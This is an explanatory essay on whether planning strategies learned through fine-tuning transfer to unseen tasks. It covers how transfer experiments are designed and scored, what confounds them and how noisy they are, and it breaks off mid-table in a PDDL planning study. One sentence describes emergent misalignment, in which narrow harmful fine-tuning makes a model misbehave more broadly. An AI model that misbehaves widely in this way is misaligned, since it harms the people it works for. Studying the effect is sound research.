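# Do planning strategies learned by fine-tuning transfer to other tasks, and how can strategy be told from surface imitation?

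## What would it mean for a planning strategy to transfer?

Transfer of learning means using what was learned on one task to do another. Psychologists have studied it in people since at least 1901, when Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements. Training a language model on worked plans for one kind of problem usually improves its plans for that kind of problem. The model may have learned a way of planning that would help with other tasks, or it may have learned only to imitate how the training plans look.

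### How a model learns from worked plans

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic estimates that a token in its Claude models is about 3.5 English characters long. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model gets most of its ability from pre-training, in which developers adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, uses "base model" for the model this stage produces. Fine-tuning experiments need a broader definition, in which the base model is whatever model the researchers started from, even if it had already been fine-tuned. Researchers measure every gain against that model.

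Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on a much smaller set of prompts with example responses. For each example, it raises the probability of every token in the response, given the tokens before it. It does this whether a token carries the reasoning or is only a habit of phrasing, so if every example plan starts with the same word, SFT reinforces that word too.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. One variant checks the answers automatically and doesn't show the model how to reach them. As *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a program gives 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise, sometimes with a bonus for formatting the answer properly.

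Many models write intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before the final answer. The opening of a response is its first tokens or first step. Researchers sometimes write the opening themselves and let the model continue from it, which is called prefilling.

### Two models and a pile of blocks

The standard toy problem in planning research has a robot arm and some blocks on a table. The arm can pick a block up from the table, put it back down, stack it on another block, or unstack it from the block below. Say block C sits on block A, with B beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A correct plan unstacks C from A and puts it down, picks up B and stacks it on C, then picks up A and stacks it on B.

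Researchers usually write such problems in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning. A PDDL domain lists the possible actions, each with preconditions that must hold before the action and effects that hold after it. A PDDL problem adds a starting state and a goal. A program can execute a proposed plan step by step and check whether it reaches the goal. The valid plan rate is the share of generated plans that pass this check. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) use it as their main measure in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* and give no partial credit.

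Suppose two models are fine-tuned on problems that all start with a tower that has to be taken apart, so every worked plan begins with "unstack". One model learns to work backwards from the goal. To get A on B and B on C, the last move must put A on B, because B cannot go onto C while A is on top of it. B must go onto C before that, and C must come off A before A can move. Reversing these steps gives the plan. The other model learns to write "unstack" first and otherwise plans as the base model would. Both models improve, and they may improve by the same amount if the base model mostly made mistakes on the first move.

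A planning strategy, such as working backwards from the goal, is a procedure for choosing and ordering steps that one can describe without task-specific terms. Surface imitation copies the training examples' wording, format, length or typical first steps (such as "unstack") without the procedure behind them.

A delivery problem distinguishes the two models. A van is at the depot, and a parcel at the station has to reach the school. The available actions are drive, load and unload. The backward model starts from the last action, which must be to unload the parcel at the school. That requires the parcel to be in the van and the van to be at the school. The parcel can only be loaded at the station, so the van has to go there first. The resulting plan is to drive to the station, load the parcel, drive to the school and unload it. The other model begins with "unstack the parcel", an action that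 does not exist in this problem, or perhaps with the nearest available word, "unload", while the van is still empty. Neither action is possible, so the checker rejects the plan at its first line.

In the usual terms, the block problems are the source and the deliveries are the target. Suppose the base model solves 20% of block problems and 10% of deliveries, and both fine-tuned models solve 80% of block problems. Each has an in-domain gain of 60 points. If the backward model now solves 50% of deliveries and the other still solves 10%, their cross-domain gains are 40 points and zero, so the models differ only in cross-domain gain. With several datasets, researchers arrange the results in a transfer matrix, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. Transfer is asymmetric when training on A helps on B more than training on B helps on A.

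The best-known warning about surface imitation is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which appeared when many developers were fine-tuning open models on the outputs of OpenAI's ChatGPT. The researchers trained a series of such models, and crowd workers rated about 70% of their outputs as good as ChatGPT's or better. The models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the open model LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time after training on the most data. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt used a list 83% of the time. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after this broad imitation training. Training on about 6,000 examples made to resemble that test brought the score to 27, close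 to ChatGPT's 31.

That finding is dated, and it concerned facts more than procedures. Fine-tuning a "student" model on a stronger "teacher" model's outputs is now called distillation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a cheap and efficient way to pass on capability, in some cases with as few as 1,000 examples. The student still picks up the teacher's style as well. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a small model backtracked (abandoned a line of reasoning and tried another) in every one of its traces before training. After SFT on a teacher's traces, only 10.6% of which backtracked, it did so in 12.6%. Sounding like the teacher therefore doesn't show how much a student has learned.

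### Four distances

Transfer can be short or long. Four distances are worth keeping apart.

| Distance | What changes | With the blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | Only the particular problems | New towers from the same source, all of which must come down |
| Same subject, new dataset | Wording, notation, size or mix of problems | Another author's block problems, some with every block on the table at the start |
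| New subject | Topic and vocabulary, though the form of the task stays | Containers in a port, which a crane lifts and sets down one at a time |
| New kind of task | The available actions | Parcels and a van |

Each step removes something a surface imitator could rely on. New problems from the same dataset remove almost nothing, since "unstack" is still the right way to begin. Very high scores on them are therefore weak evidence of a strategy. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on block stacking or parcel logistics produced valid plans for 99.2% of unseen problems of the same kind. Starting from this result, the paper examines whether the models had recovered the rules of the domain at all.

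A learned strategy can stop applying on a new dataset in the same subject. For example, a strategy of unstacking blocks first has no use when every block starts on the table. Sometimes a change of notation is enough to prevent transfer. *SATQuest* (2025) reports that a model trained by RL on logic problems in mathematical notation barely improved on logically equivalent problems told as stories or written in a machine-readable format. On the machine-readable problems, it tended to produce long, flawed reasoning in the style it had practised.

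Testing a model on a new subject changes the vocabulary but not the format of the solutions. A model that has learned from maths solutions to number its steps and box its answer can do better in physics just by using that format, without having learned which step should come first. A new kind of task also changes the available actions, so little can carry over except the planning procedure. Belcamino and colleagues' model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in its training domains but none in two unfamiliar domains.

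The order is not strict, however. A model can fail on the subject it was trained on when the notation is unfamiliar, yet succeed on a new subject in familiar notation. Failure on a task close to the training task may mean only that the model could not read the problem. For example, a model that works backwards correctly will still fail if it misreads where the blocks are.

### Other reasons for a gain

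A higher score can come from a reusable strategy, from surface imitation, or from several other causes, and more than one can contribute at once.

The base model may have had the ability already. Perhaps it worked backwards on one attempt in fifty, and training made it do so most of the time. This is called elicitation, and it differs from teaching the model something new. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the arithmetic for RL that keeps a model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the base model's probability for each response by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. R is the response's score, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. If β is 0.2 and correct plans score 1 while all others score 0, correct plans that made up 2% of the base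 model's attempts rise to about 75%. If they were one in a billion, they remain rarer than one in six million. A large gain therefore doesn't require a new ability, and Li and Liu conclude that improvement after SFT or RL does not by itself show whether training elicited an ability or created one.

One way to look for elicitation is to give the base model many tries. Yue and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's traces for the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of them.

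*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), by contrast, argues that RL improves the small steps a model can already manage, and so builds long chains of reasoning that the base model did not have. This matters for planning because plans are long chains of steps. A ten-step plan works about 3% of the time if each step has a 70% chance of success, and about 60% of the time if each step has a 95% chance. Whether that improvement counts as a new ability or a more reliable old one depends partly on how many attempts the base model is allowed.

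Transfer is harder to interpret after distillation, because a teacher's traces contain facts as well as methods. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike RL, can introduce new reasoning patterns. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) attributes the student's wider ability to new knowledge instead. In its experiment, the student trained only on the teacher's responses to questions the base model could already sometimes answer. The student improved on the easier questions and got worse on the hardest, much as under RL. A model that gets better at deliveries after training on a strong teacher's plans may therefore have learned more facts about deliveries rather than a planning strategy.

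The format of the answer can also affect the score. A marking program that looks for the answer in one place will miss it in another, and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) calls the resulting loss of points a well-known issue. The effect can run in either direction. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first measured a 3-point loss in common-sense reasoning, present in all 12 of its fine-tuned models. When it repeated the same 300 questions and requested only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, and the paper withdrew the claim.

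Familiarity with a test involves more than knowing its format. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares a maths model with fine-tuned versions that scored about 27 points higher on average. Most of the gap closed after the base model also received some RL on the task, although distillation from strong teachers could leave a lasting advantage. But familiarity with the format does not explain every gain. In *WildSci* (2026), the share of responses with a readable answer levelled off at around 95% within 20 training steps, while accuracy kept rising.

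Fine-tuning also changes how much a model writes, and a longer response gives it more room to work through a problem. The evidence that length alone raises accuracy is weak. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) found that longer responses coincided with higher accuracy on two training sets, but on another, ordinary SFT gave the longest responses and much lower accuracy than the alternatives. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that some openings lengthen a response but lower the score.

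Finally, a model can learn a real procedure that works in only one domain. In block-stacking problems, for example, it could learn to put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. This procedure solves any such problem, though often with wasted moves, and it would still work on a different dataset of block problems. It is useless for delivering a parcel by van, because there is no table to clear things onto. A model that had learned it would show no cross-domain gain on deliveries, just like the model that had only learned to write "unstack". Block problems that start with every block on the table would distinguish the two, because the first model would start building, while the second would still write "unstack" when no block is on another.

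## How is a train-on-one, test-on-another experiment built and scored?

The smallest complete transfer experiment uses two datasets, such as block stacking and parcel delivery. Before training, researchers set aside test problems from each, keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the split. They fine-tune one copy of the base model on the block plans, another on the delivery plans and a third on both, all with the same settings. Then the three fine-tuned models and the base model attempt both sets of test problems, and the same program scores every answer.

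The results fill a transfer matrix. The numbers here are invented.

| Training data | Block problems solved | Deliveries solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20% | 40% |
| Blocks | 80% | 50% |
| Deliveries | 23% | 80% |
| Both | 79% | 81% |

Training on blocks produced an in-domain gain of 60 points (80 − 20) and a cross-domain gain of 10 points (50 − 40). Training on deliveries produced an in-domain gain of 40 points and a cross-domain gain of 3. Each gain compares two cells in the same column, so it doesn't matter that one test is harder. The model solved 40% of deliveries before fine-tuning, so without the base-model row, its 50% after training on blocks would look like impressive transfer.

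The bottom row shows whether one model can learn both tasks without losing either. It can also show whether training on one dataset improves results on the other task, but a model trained on both has usually seen twice as many examples. *CrossTrace* (2026), which concerns reasoning traces for proposing scientific hypotheses, avoids this imbalance by training three models on 1,180 examples each. One training set was half CrossTrace and half HypoGen, a computer-science dataset. On the HypoGen test, the mixed model nearly matched a model trained on HypoGen alone. The paper concludes that the 590 CrossTrace examples made up for the missing 590 HypoGen examples. But 590 HypoGen examples may be enough by themselves, and testing that would require a model trained on only those.

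Using more datasets makes it easier to tell whether a training set is generally useful or just happened to suit one test set. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) tests whether models revise a belief after its support is withdrawn, using a train-test matrix of four domains. Gains were larger and more consistent within the training domain than on other domains. Training on the Priority domain helped on some of the others but not all, and the pattern varied by model. With only two domains, the researchers could have found good transfer or none, depending on which two they picked.

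### Why transfer ratios mislead

The transfer ratio is the cross-domain gain divided by the in-domain gain. It is meant to help compare training sets that produce different in-domain gains. In the invented matrix, the ratio is 10/60, or 0.17, for blocks and 3/40, or 0.08, for deliveries. The Transferability Index, used in work on mathematics, is a published score of this kind.

These ratios are unreliable when the in-domain gain is small. Suppose a weak set of block plans raises the block score from 20% to 22% and the delivery score from 40% to 43%. Its ratio is 1.5, about nine times that of the good block plans, even though the weak plans improved both scores by less. A block score of 21% instead of 22% would make the ratio 3, and a score of 19% would make it negative.

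A target near its ceiling causes the opposite problem. If the base model already solves 96% of deliveries, no training can add more than 4 points. A block dataset with an in-domain gain of 60 points then has a ratio of at most 0.07, no matter how general the strategy it teaches.

Dividing the transfer gain by the gain from training on the target task itself is sometimes more informative. Training on deliveries raised the delivery score by 40 points and training on blocks raised it by 10, so training on blocks produced a quarter of the gain. This ratio is easier to interpret because both gains come from the same test, but it also becomes unstable when training on the target task barely helps. No ratio can replace the raw scores, and a reader who has the full matrix of scores can calculate any of these ratios.

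### Control rows

The 10-point gain on deliveries could come from a planning strategy or from another cause, such as a familiar format. Extra rows in the matrix, again with invented scores, test these explanations.

| Control row | Deliveries solved | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with a good prompt | 45% | Whether clear instructions would have been enough |
| Trained on block answers without the reasoning | 46% | Whether the worked reasoning matters |
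| Trained on equally long plans from an unrelated task | 44% | Whether any fine-tuning on long, orderly answers would help |

If these were real results, at most 4 of the 10 points would be evidence of an effect specific to the reasoning in the block plans.

The prompt matters because base models often do badly for trivial reasons. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's maths model. Putting each question in the official chat template, the standard markup for conversations, sharply lowered the base model's score on the MATH-500 test. Without the template, the base model scored about as well as the same model after RL, so much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template. A fair comparison therefore uses the best prompt researchers can find for the base model and gives the fine-tuned models the same opportunity.

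Training on answers alone exposes the model to the same problems, vocabulary and answer format, but not to the planning. In maths the answer might be a single number, but in block stacking it is a list of actions, so the control keeps the list and removes the reasoning that led to it. If this model does as well on deliveries as one trained with the reasoning, the written reasoning added nothing that transferred. The model could still have learned a strategy from the action lists.

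Training a model on plans from an unrelated task controls for the general effects of fine-tuning, which can be large. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 general examples, none of them versions of the test problems. Its score on half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, rose by 7.8 points. Replacing 5% of the examples with reworded problems from the other half of MuSR added another 9.9 points. A comparison with only the base model would have attributed the whole 17.7 points to the reworded problems. The control's score can also fall during training, which widens the gap. With the smaller Olmo 3 model, the run without reworded problems fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth pass through the data, and this decline accounts for part of the 11.4-point gap at the end.

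Researchers also have to decide what counts as equal training. With 32 examples per step, three passes through 1,000 examples take about 94 steps, while three passes through 10,000 take about 938, so the second model gets ten times as many steps as well as more data. Equalising the steps means showing the smaller dataset about 30 times, which may lead the model to memorise it. Both choices affect the comparison, so a careful experiment reports results for each. Comparing the two directions of transfer also requires training sets matched in size and variety. To test whether the first step of the answer explains the gain, researchers can have the base model continue from the fine-tuned model's opening words.

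### Problems the model has already seen

Developers usually look for leaked test problems by searching the training data for long runs of identical words. This misses problems with the same solution but different wording, which Spiesberger and colleagues call soft contamination. They collected such pairs of programming problems from Olmo 3's training data and ran published filters over them, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs.

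After Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of the MuSR problems, its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. On TrueDetective, a separate set of mystery stories, it stayed at 28% to 30%. A researcher who tested only on held-out MuSR problems might have concluded that the model had become much better at reasoning. The flat TrueDetective score is weak evidence against that conclusion, because random guessing gets about 24% and the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. On programming problems, the gain did carry over to a related test, HumanEval, where the score rose from 55% to 67%. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related control test on which the model scores well above chance.

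Overlap harms a transfer experiment most when the source dataset contains reworded problems from the target. A model that remembers the solutions then gets a higher cross-domain score, which is meant to show whether it learned a strategy.

Keeping the two datasets separate doesn't help if the target problems were in the base model's pre-training data. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer test, neither model completed any problem exactly.

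A model that has memorized this much of a test may score higher after almost any training that helps it recall the answers. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, even random rewards raised Qwen's score on MATH-500, but only correct rewards produced steady gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. Experimenters can guard against this problem by using target problems created after the base model's training data were collected, and by repeating the experiment with an unrelated family of models.

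### One generator behind two domains

Researchers often write a program to generate new problems, and a model can learn patterns specific to that program. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) demonstrates this with BERT, an early language model from Google, and logic problems generated by two methods. After training on problems from one method, BERT was almost perfect on new problems from that method but much worse on problems from the other, although the rules of logic were the same. Training on problems from both methods made it almost perfect on both, but accuracy dropped sharply again when the researchers slightly altered one of the methods.

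When the same generator produces the problems in two domains, those problems share patterns, so transfer between the domains may have little to do with reasoning. This difficulty arises in a study of estimation, *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, June 2026), which reported that training on sports problems improved a model's answers about healthcare.

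In their pipeline, a language model writes a short scenario with questions, then turns the scenario into a probabilistic program, which specifies how hidden quantities, such as an athlete's skill, lead to the results in the scenario. Running the program gives a probability for each possible answer from 0 to 100, and the model under study learns to reproduce those probabilities. The researchers generated about 5,000 scenarios each for sports, healthcare and a general category. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, and measured how far the models' average answers were from the programs'.

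Training on sports alone reduced the error on healthcare, and training on all domains reduced it further. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the sports data taught "some domain-general inductive behavior".

The healthcare scenarios kept the structure of a sports contest, even though patients don't usually compete in teams, because only the prompt for writing the scenario differed between the domains. In the sports example given to the scenario-writing model, Jamie and Gale beat Sam and Jordan in a diving contest, and a question asks where Jamie's skill ranks among 100 random athletes. In a healthcare scenario, seven patients "responded better" than seven others in a metabolic test, and a question asks where Taylor's insulin sensitivity ranks among 100 random patients. Another asks which group would do better next time, and by how much. Both domains used the same kinds of question, the same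 scale and the same convention that a low number favours the first group.

A model could therefore improve on healthcare by learning what the scale means and how much the programs typically adjust an estimate after one win. This is more plausible because Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger model from Google, had a larger error on these problems than Llama-3-8B did before fine-tuning. That result would be surprising if the score measured only skill at estimation.

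As a control, Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model on Gemini's direct answers to the scenarios. Its training covers the same problems and answer format, so it helps isolate the value of the programs' answers. But it can't separate sound estimation from patterns particular to the programs, because the same kind of program produced the answers in both domains.

Tests from outside the pipeline are better evidence. On OpenEstimate, which tests estimation on real-world data, fine-tuning on the pipeline's data cut Llama's average error from 29.0 to 23.3. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.2%. Some skill at numerical estimation seems to have transferred beyond the pipeline, though the outside tests provide little evidence about the sports data specifically.

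Varying the subject and the task separately can show how each affects transfer. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) does this for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave more widely. Its matrix has 12 training sets, each combining a subject with a task, and uses the same 12 combinations as tests. In all three models, the misalignment carried over well to new subjects but weakened sharply when the task changed. If planning follows the same pattern, an experiment that changes only the subject will overstate how broadly a strategy transfers.

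A shared answer format can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. In *CrossTrace*, 1,180 examples were enough to make every response follow the required structure. To keep the effect of format out of the cross-domain gain, researchers can use a different format for the target, or report how many answers the scoring program couldn't parse and what share of the rest were correct.

### Choosing which version of the model to test

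Training produces a series of saved versions of the model, called checkpoints. Researchers usually keep one, and their choice affects the score. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) found a gap of 3.5 points between the best and worst checkpoints in the median run.

Choosing the checkpoint that does best on the target task makes transfer look better than it is. If a block-trained model is chosen for its delivery score, its results no longer show what block training alone achieves. The highest score is also likely to be partly luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores vary independently, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 3 points above the checkpoints' true level. In practice, the effect is smaller because checkpoints from one run make many of the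 same mistakes.

Researchers in image recognition met this problem earlier. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes three ways to choose a model: by its score on held-out data from the training domains, by leaving out one training domain at a time and testing on it, or by its score on the target. The paper calls the last an "oracle" and limits how often a method may use it. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that the 2020 paper also found that most of the reported gains on one test, Colored MNIST, disappeared without access to the target.

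Researchers can legitimately use held-out source problems to choose a checkpoint, but they need to choose the measure carefully. Many use validation loss, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the example responses. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compared validation loss with success on held-out agent tasks. In 10 of 11 runs, validation loss was lowest after the first pass through the data, while the most successful checkpoint came from the third pass or later.

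Keeping the last checkpoint works about as well as choosing one. In Chang and colleagues' maths experiments, choosing by accuracy on about 300 held-out problems beat the last checkpoint by 0.01 points, with a margin of error of about a third of a point. Fixing the number of training steps in advance and testing the final model is therefore a reasonable default, and it uses no information about the target.

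### Error bars from the test problems

A test contains only a sample of the problems it could have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual estimate of the resulting uncertainty. If a model solves a proportion p of n independent problems, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score.

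In the invented matrix, the block-trained model solved 50% of deliveries. With 500 test problems, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 54%. With 30 problems, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/30) = 0.091, or 9.1 points, and the interval runs from about 32% to 68%. The gain from 40% to 50% on 30 problems would be three more correct answers.

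Tests of 30 problems are common in this field because many use one year of the AIME, an American school maths competition whose two annual papers contain 30 problems in total. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that the same model's score on the 2024 problems could vary by up to 15% across 20 runs that differed only in the random choice of tokens.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the formula understates the uncertainty in small tests. In their simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time even with 100 problems. When a model scores 0% or 100%, the formula wrongly gives an error of zero. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. If a model solves none of 30 problems, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 11%, so a score of zero on a small test is compatible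 with some transfer.

A cross-domain gain is the difference between two scores, and both have sampling error. If the scores of 20% and 23% in the invented matrix had come from two separate groups of 500 problems, the standard error of the difference would be 2.6 points, and the 3-point gain could easily be due to chance. But both models attempted the same problems, so researchers can compare them problem by problem.

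The standard error of this paired comparison depends on how many answers changed. Suppose training on deliveries led the model to solve 25 block problems it had previously failed and fail 10 it had previously solved. The net gain is 15 out of 500, or 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2, so the interval excludes zero. If the model had gained 60 problems and lost 45, the net gain would be the same, but the standard error would be 2.0 and the interval would include zero. The matrix would be identical in both cases, which is a good reason to publish the results for each problem. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* loses some of the advantage of pairing because it compares its fine-tuned models with a baseline whose starting conversations were generated separately.

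Averaging several answers to each problem makes even smaller differences between models detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 problems. For two models that score near 50%, an unpaired comparison can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

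None of this helps if the problems aren't independent. Researchers learn less from 500 deliveries on 50 maps than from 500 deliveries on 500 maps, because a model that misreads one map may fail all ten problems on that map. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

### Variation between training runs

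Test-set error bars apply to one trained model and don't include variation between training runs. Training the same model again with a different random seed, which changes the starting values and the order of the examples, can produce a noticeably different model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* repeated one fine-tuning run three times and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or method the paper had measured, while the error bar for its 1,000 test problems was only 3.4 points either way. In the lowest-scoring run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others.

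The paper gives a formula for how many seeds each side of a comparison needs in order to detect a difference Δ with 90% probability, at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≳ 2((1.96 + 1.28)σ/Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds, about 4.4 points in this case. By this formula, detecting a 10-point gain takes four or five seeds for each training set, and detecting a 3-point gain takes about 45. Few experiments run close to 45 seeds, so small cross-domain gains from single runs deserve little weight.

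The variation between seeds differs a great deal by task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a standard deviation of about 4 points on one language test and less than 0.3 on another, possibly because the second had more training data. A small spread between seeds also does not mean that a result is precise. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), three runs of one method averaged 8.9% on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The standard error from having only 30 problems is about 5 points at that score. Comparing seeds cannot reveal that part of the error, as Wang points out, because all three runs used the same problems.

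Cross-domain scores can vary far more between seeds than in-domain scores. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes an earlier experiment with 50 copies of a small model trained on a symbol-replacement task. All scored above 99% on familiar kinds of problem, but their scores on one unfamiliar kind ranged from almost 0% to over 90%. The cross-domain cells of a transfer matrix may therefore need far more seeds than the in-domain cells.

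Transfer results also vary with the base model. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pre-trained 278 small models that differed only in their seeds, then fine-tuned each on a geometry task about pairs of cities. The task used cities in the Americas or cities elsewhere, and the transfer test mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 7% to 50%, though the models had been almost equally good at predicting text before fine-tuning. High in-domain accuracy didn't identify the models that would generalise. Repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds usually changed the result much less than starting from another pre-trained model. These were tiny models in an artificial world, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large ones. The finding is still a reason to repeat a transfer experiment on several base models,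 since results that are consistent across many fine-tuning seeds could hold only for the one model tested.

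## Do models fine-tuned on formal planning problems plan in domains they have not seen?

Formal planning is a strict test of whether a fine-tuned model has learned to plan. In the starkest result so far, a small model learned to plan in ten domains but failed all 500 problems from two others. Other experiments have found transfer, but mostly to problems more similar to those in training.

### A domain, a problem and a plan

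The parcel delivery can be written in only a few lines of PDDL. In the domain file's definition of "load", the names with question marks are variables, which the plan replaces with a specific parcel, van and place.

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?parcel ?van ?place)
  :precondition (and (at ?parcel ?place) (at ?van ?place))
  :effect (and (in ?parcel ?van) (not (at ?parcel ?place))))
```

The problem file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal.

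```
(:objects van1 parcel1 depot station school)
(:init (at van1 depot) (at parcel1 station))
(:goal (at parcel1 school))
```

A plan is a list of actions with the names filled in.

```
(drive van1 depot station)
(load parcel1 van1 station)
(drive van1 station school)
(unload parcel1 van1 school)
```

The checker starts from the two facts in the problem file. The first action deletes the fact that the van is at the depot and adds the fact that it is at the station. Both preconditions of "load" now hold, so the checker applies the action's effects. After the fourth action the parcel is at the school, and the plan is valid. If the plan had begun with "load", the checker would have stopped there, because the van was still at the depot. The usual checker, VAL, can also report which precondition failed.

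This makes formal planning the cleanest test bed for transfer. A plan that works counts as correct even if it looks nothing like the reference plan, and grading is equally strict in familiar and unfamiliar domains. Researchers can generate thousands of problems, and they can rename every action and object without changing which plans are valid. The main weakness is that the standard domains are old and public, so the base models' training data probably covers many of them.

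Early work showed that fine-tuned models could plan well in the domains they were trained on. Plansformer (2022) fine-tuned a code language model to write symbolic plans. Teriyaki (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 to plan for robots, which could start acting before the model had finished writing the plan. Belcamino's study later tested whether this skill carries over to new domains.

### Ten domains learned, two failed

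Belcamino and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on problems from ten domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition, including ferrying cars, running a lift and pointing satellites. A program generated 4,000 problems for each domain, a conventional search program solved them, and the validator VAL checked the solutions. The researchers used 32,000 of the 40,000 examples for training and the rest for validation. Each example paired the domain and problem files with the finished plan, without any reasoning in between.

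After three passes through the data, the model produced valid plans for an average of 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains, but its success varied widely between domains. It solved every problem in Floor-tile and Spanner, but only 56% in Parking and 16% in Satellite.

The researchers then tested the model on 250 problems from each of two new domains. In Rover, vehicles explore a planet, collect samples and send back data. In Briefcase, a briefcase carries objects between places. The model solved none of the 500 problems.

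The test included enough problems to show that the model's accuracy was close to zero. With 0 correct out of 250, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval is about 1.5%. But the 500 problems came from only two domains, so they are weak evidence of how the model would do across many domains.

Both test domains have their own actions, so they are at the far end of the distance scale. But Briefcase resembles Ferry, Transport and Miconic (the lift domain), which also consist of picking things up in one place and setting them down in another. A model that had learned a general procedure for moving things should have solved at least some Briefcase problems.

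Belcamino and colleagues read some of the failed plans and found that the syntax was correct, the actions had the right kinds of arguments, and illegal actions were fairly rare. The model mostly went in loops or wandered without getting closer to the goal. In the delivery example, a van could drive back and forth between the depot and the station, making only legal moves but never delivering the parcel.

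The model could therefore read an unfamiliar domain file well enough to find actions that the rules allowed, but it could not plan, in the sense of choosing the actions that led to the goal. This diagnosis rests on reading examples rather than counting errors. Measuring how much of the goal each plan achieved would distinguish plans that nearly succeeded from those that made little progress.

The study gives no score for the model before fine-tuning, so the exact in-domain gain is unknown. The cross-domain gain cannot be positive, because the fine-tuned score is zero. The base model probably scored close to zero as well, since the researchers considered applying RL to it directly and found that its attempts earned too little reward to learn from.

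### Three changes to the training

To investigate the failure, Belcamino and colleagues trained three more versions of the model. All three also scored zero on Rover and Briefcase, but their scores on the ten training domains differed.

For one version, a program replaced the names of all actions, objects and properties with codes such as "a_0" and "o_7". It assigned new codes for each problem, so "a_0" could mean "load" in one and "drive" in the next. Another version learned plans in a compact format without step numbers, brackets or an end marker, which a program restored before checking.

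The last version replaced imitation with RL. It started from the compact-format model after one pass of SFT and made three attempts at each problem, and VAL graded each attempt. A valid plan scored 1, a legal plan that missed the goal 0.1, an unreadable plan 0, and a plan with an illegal action −0.1.

| Domain | Standard | Renamed symbols | Compact format | Checker reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
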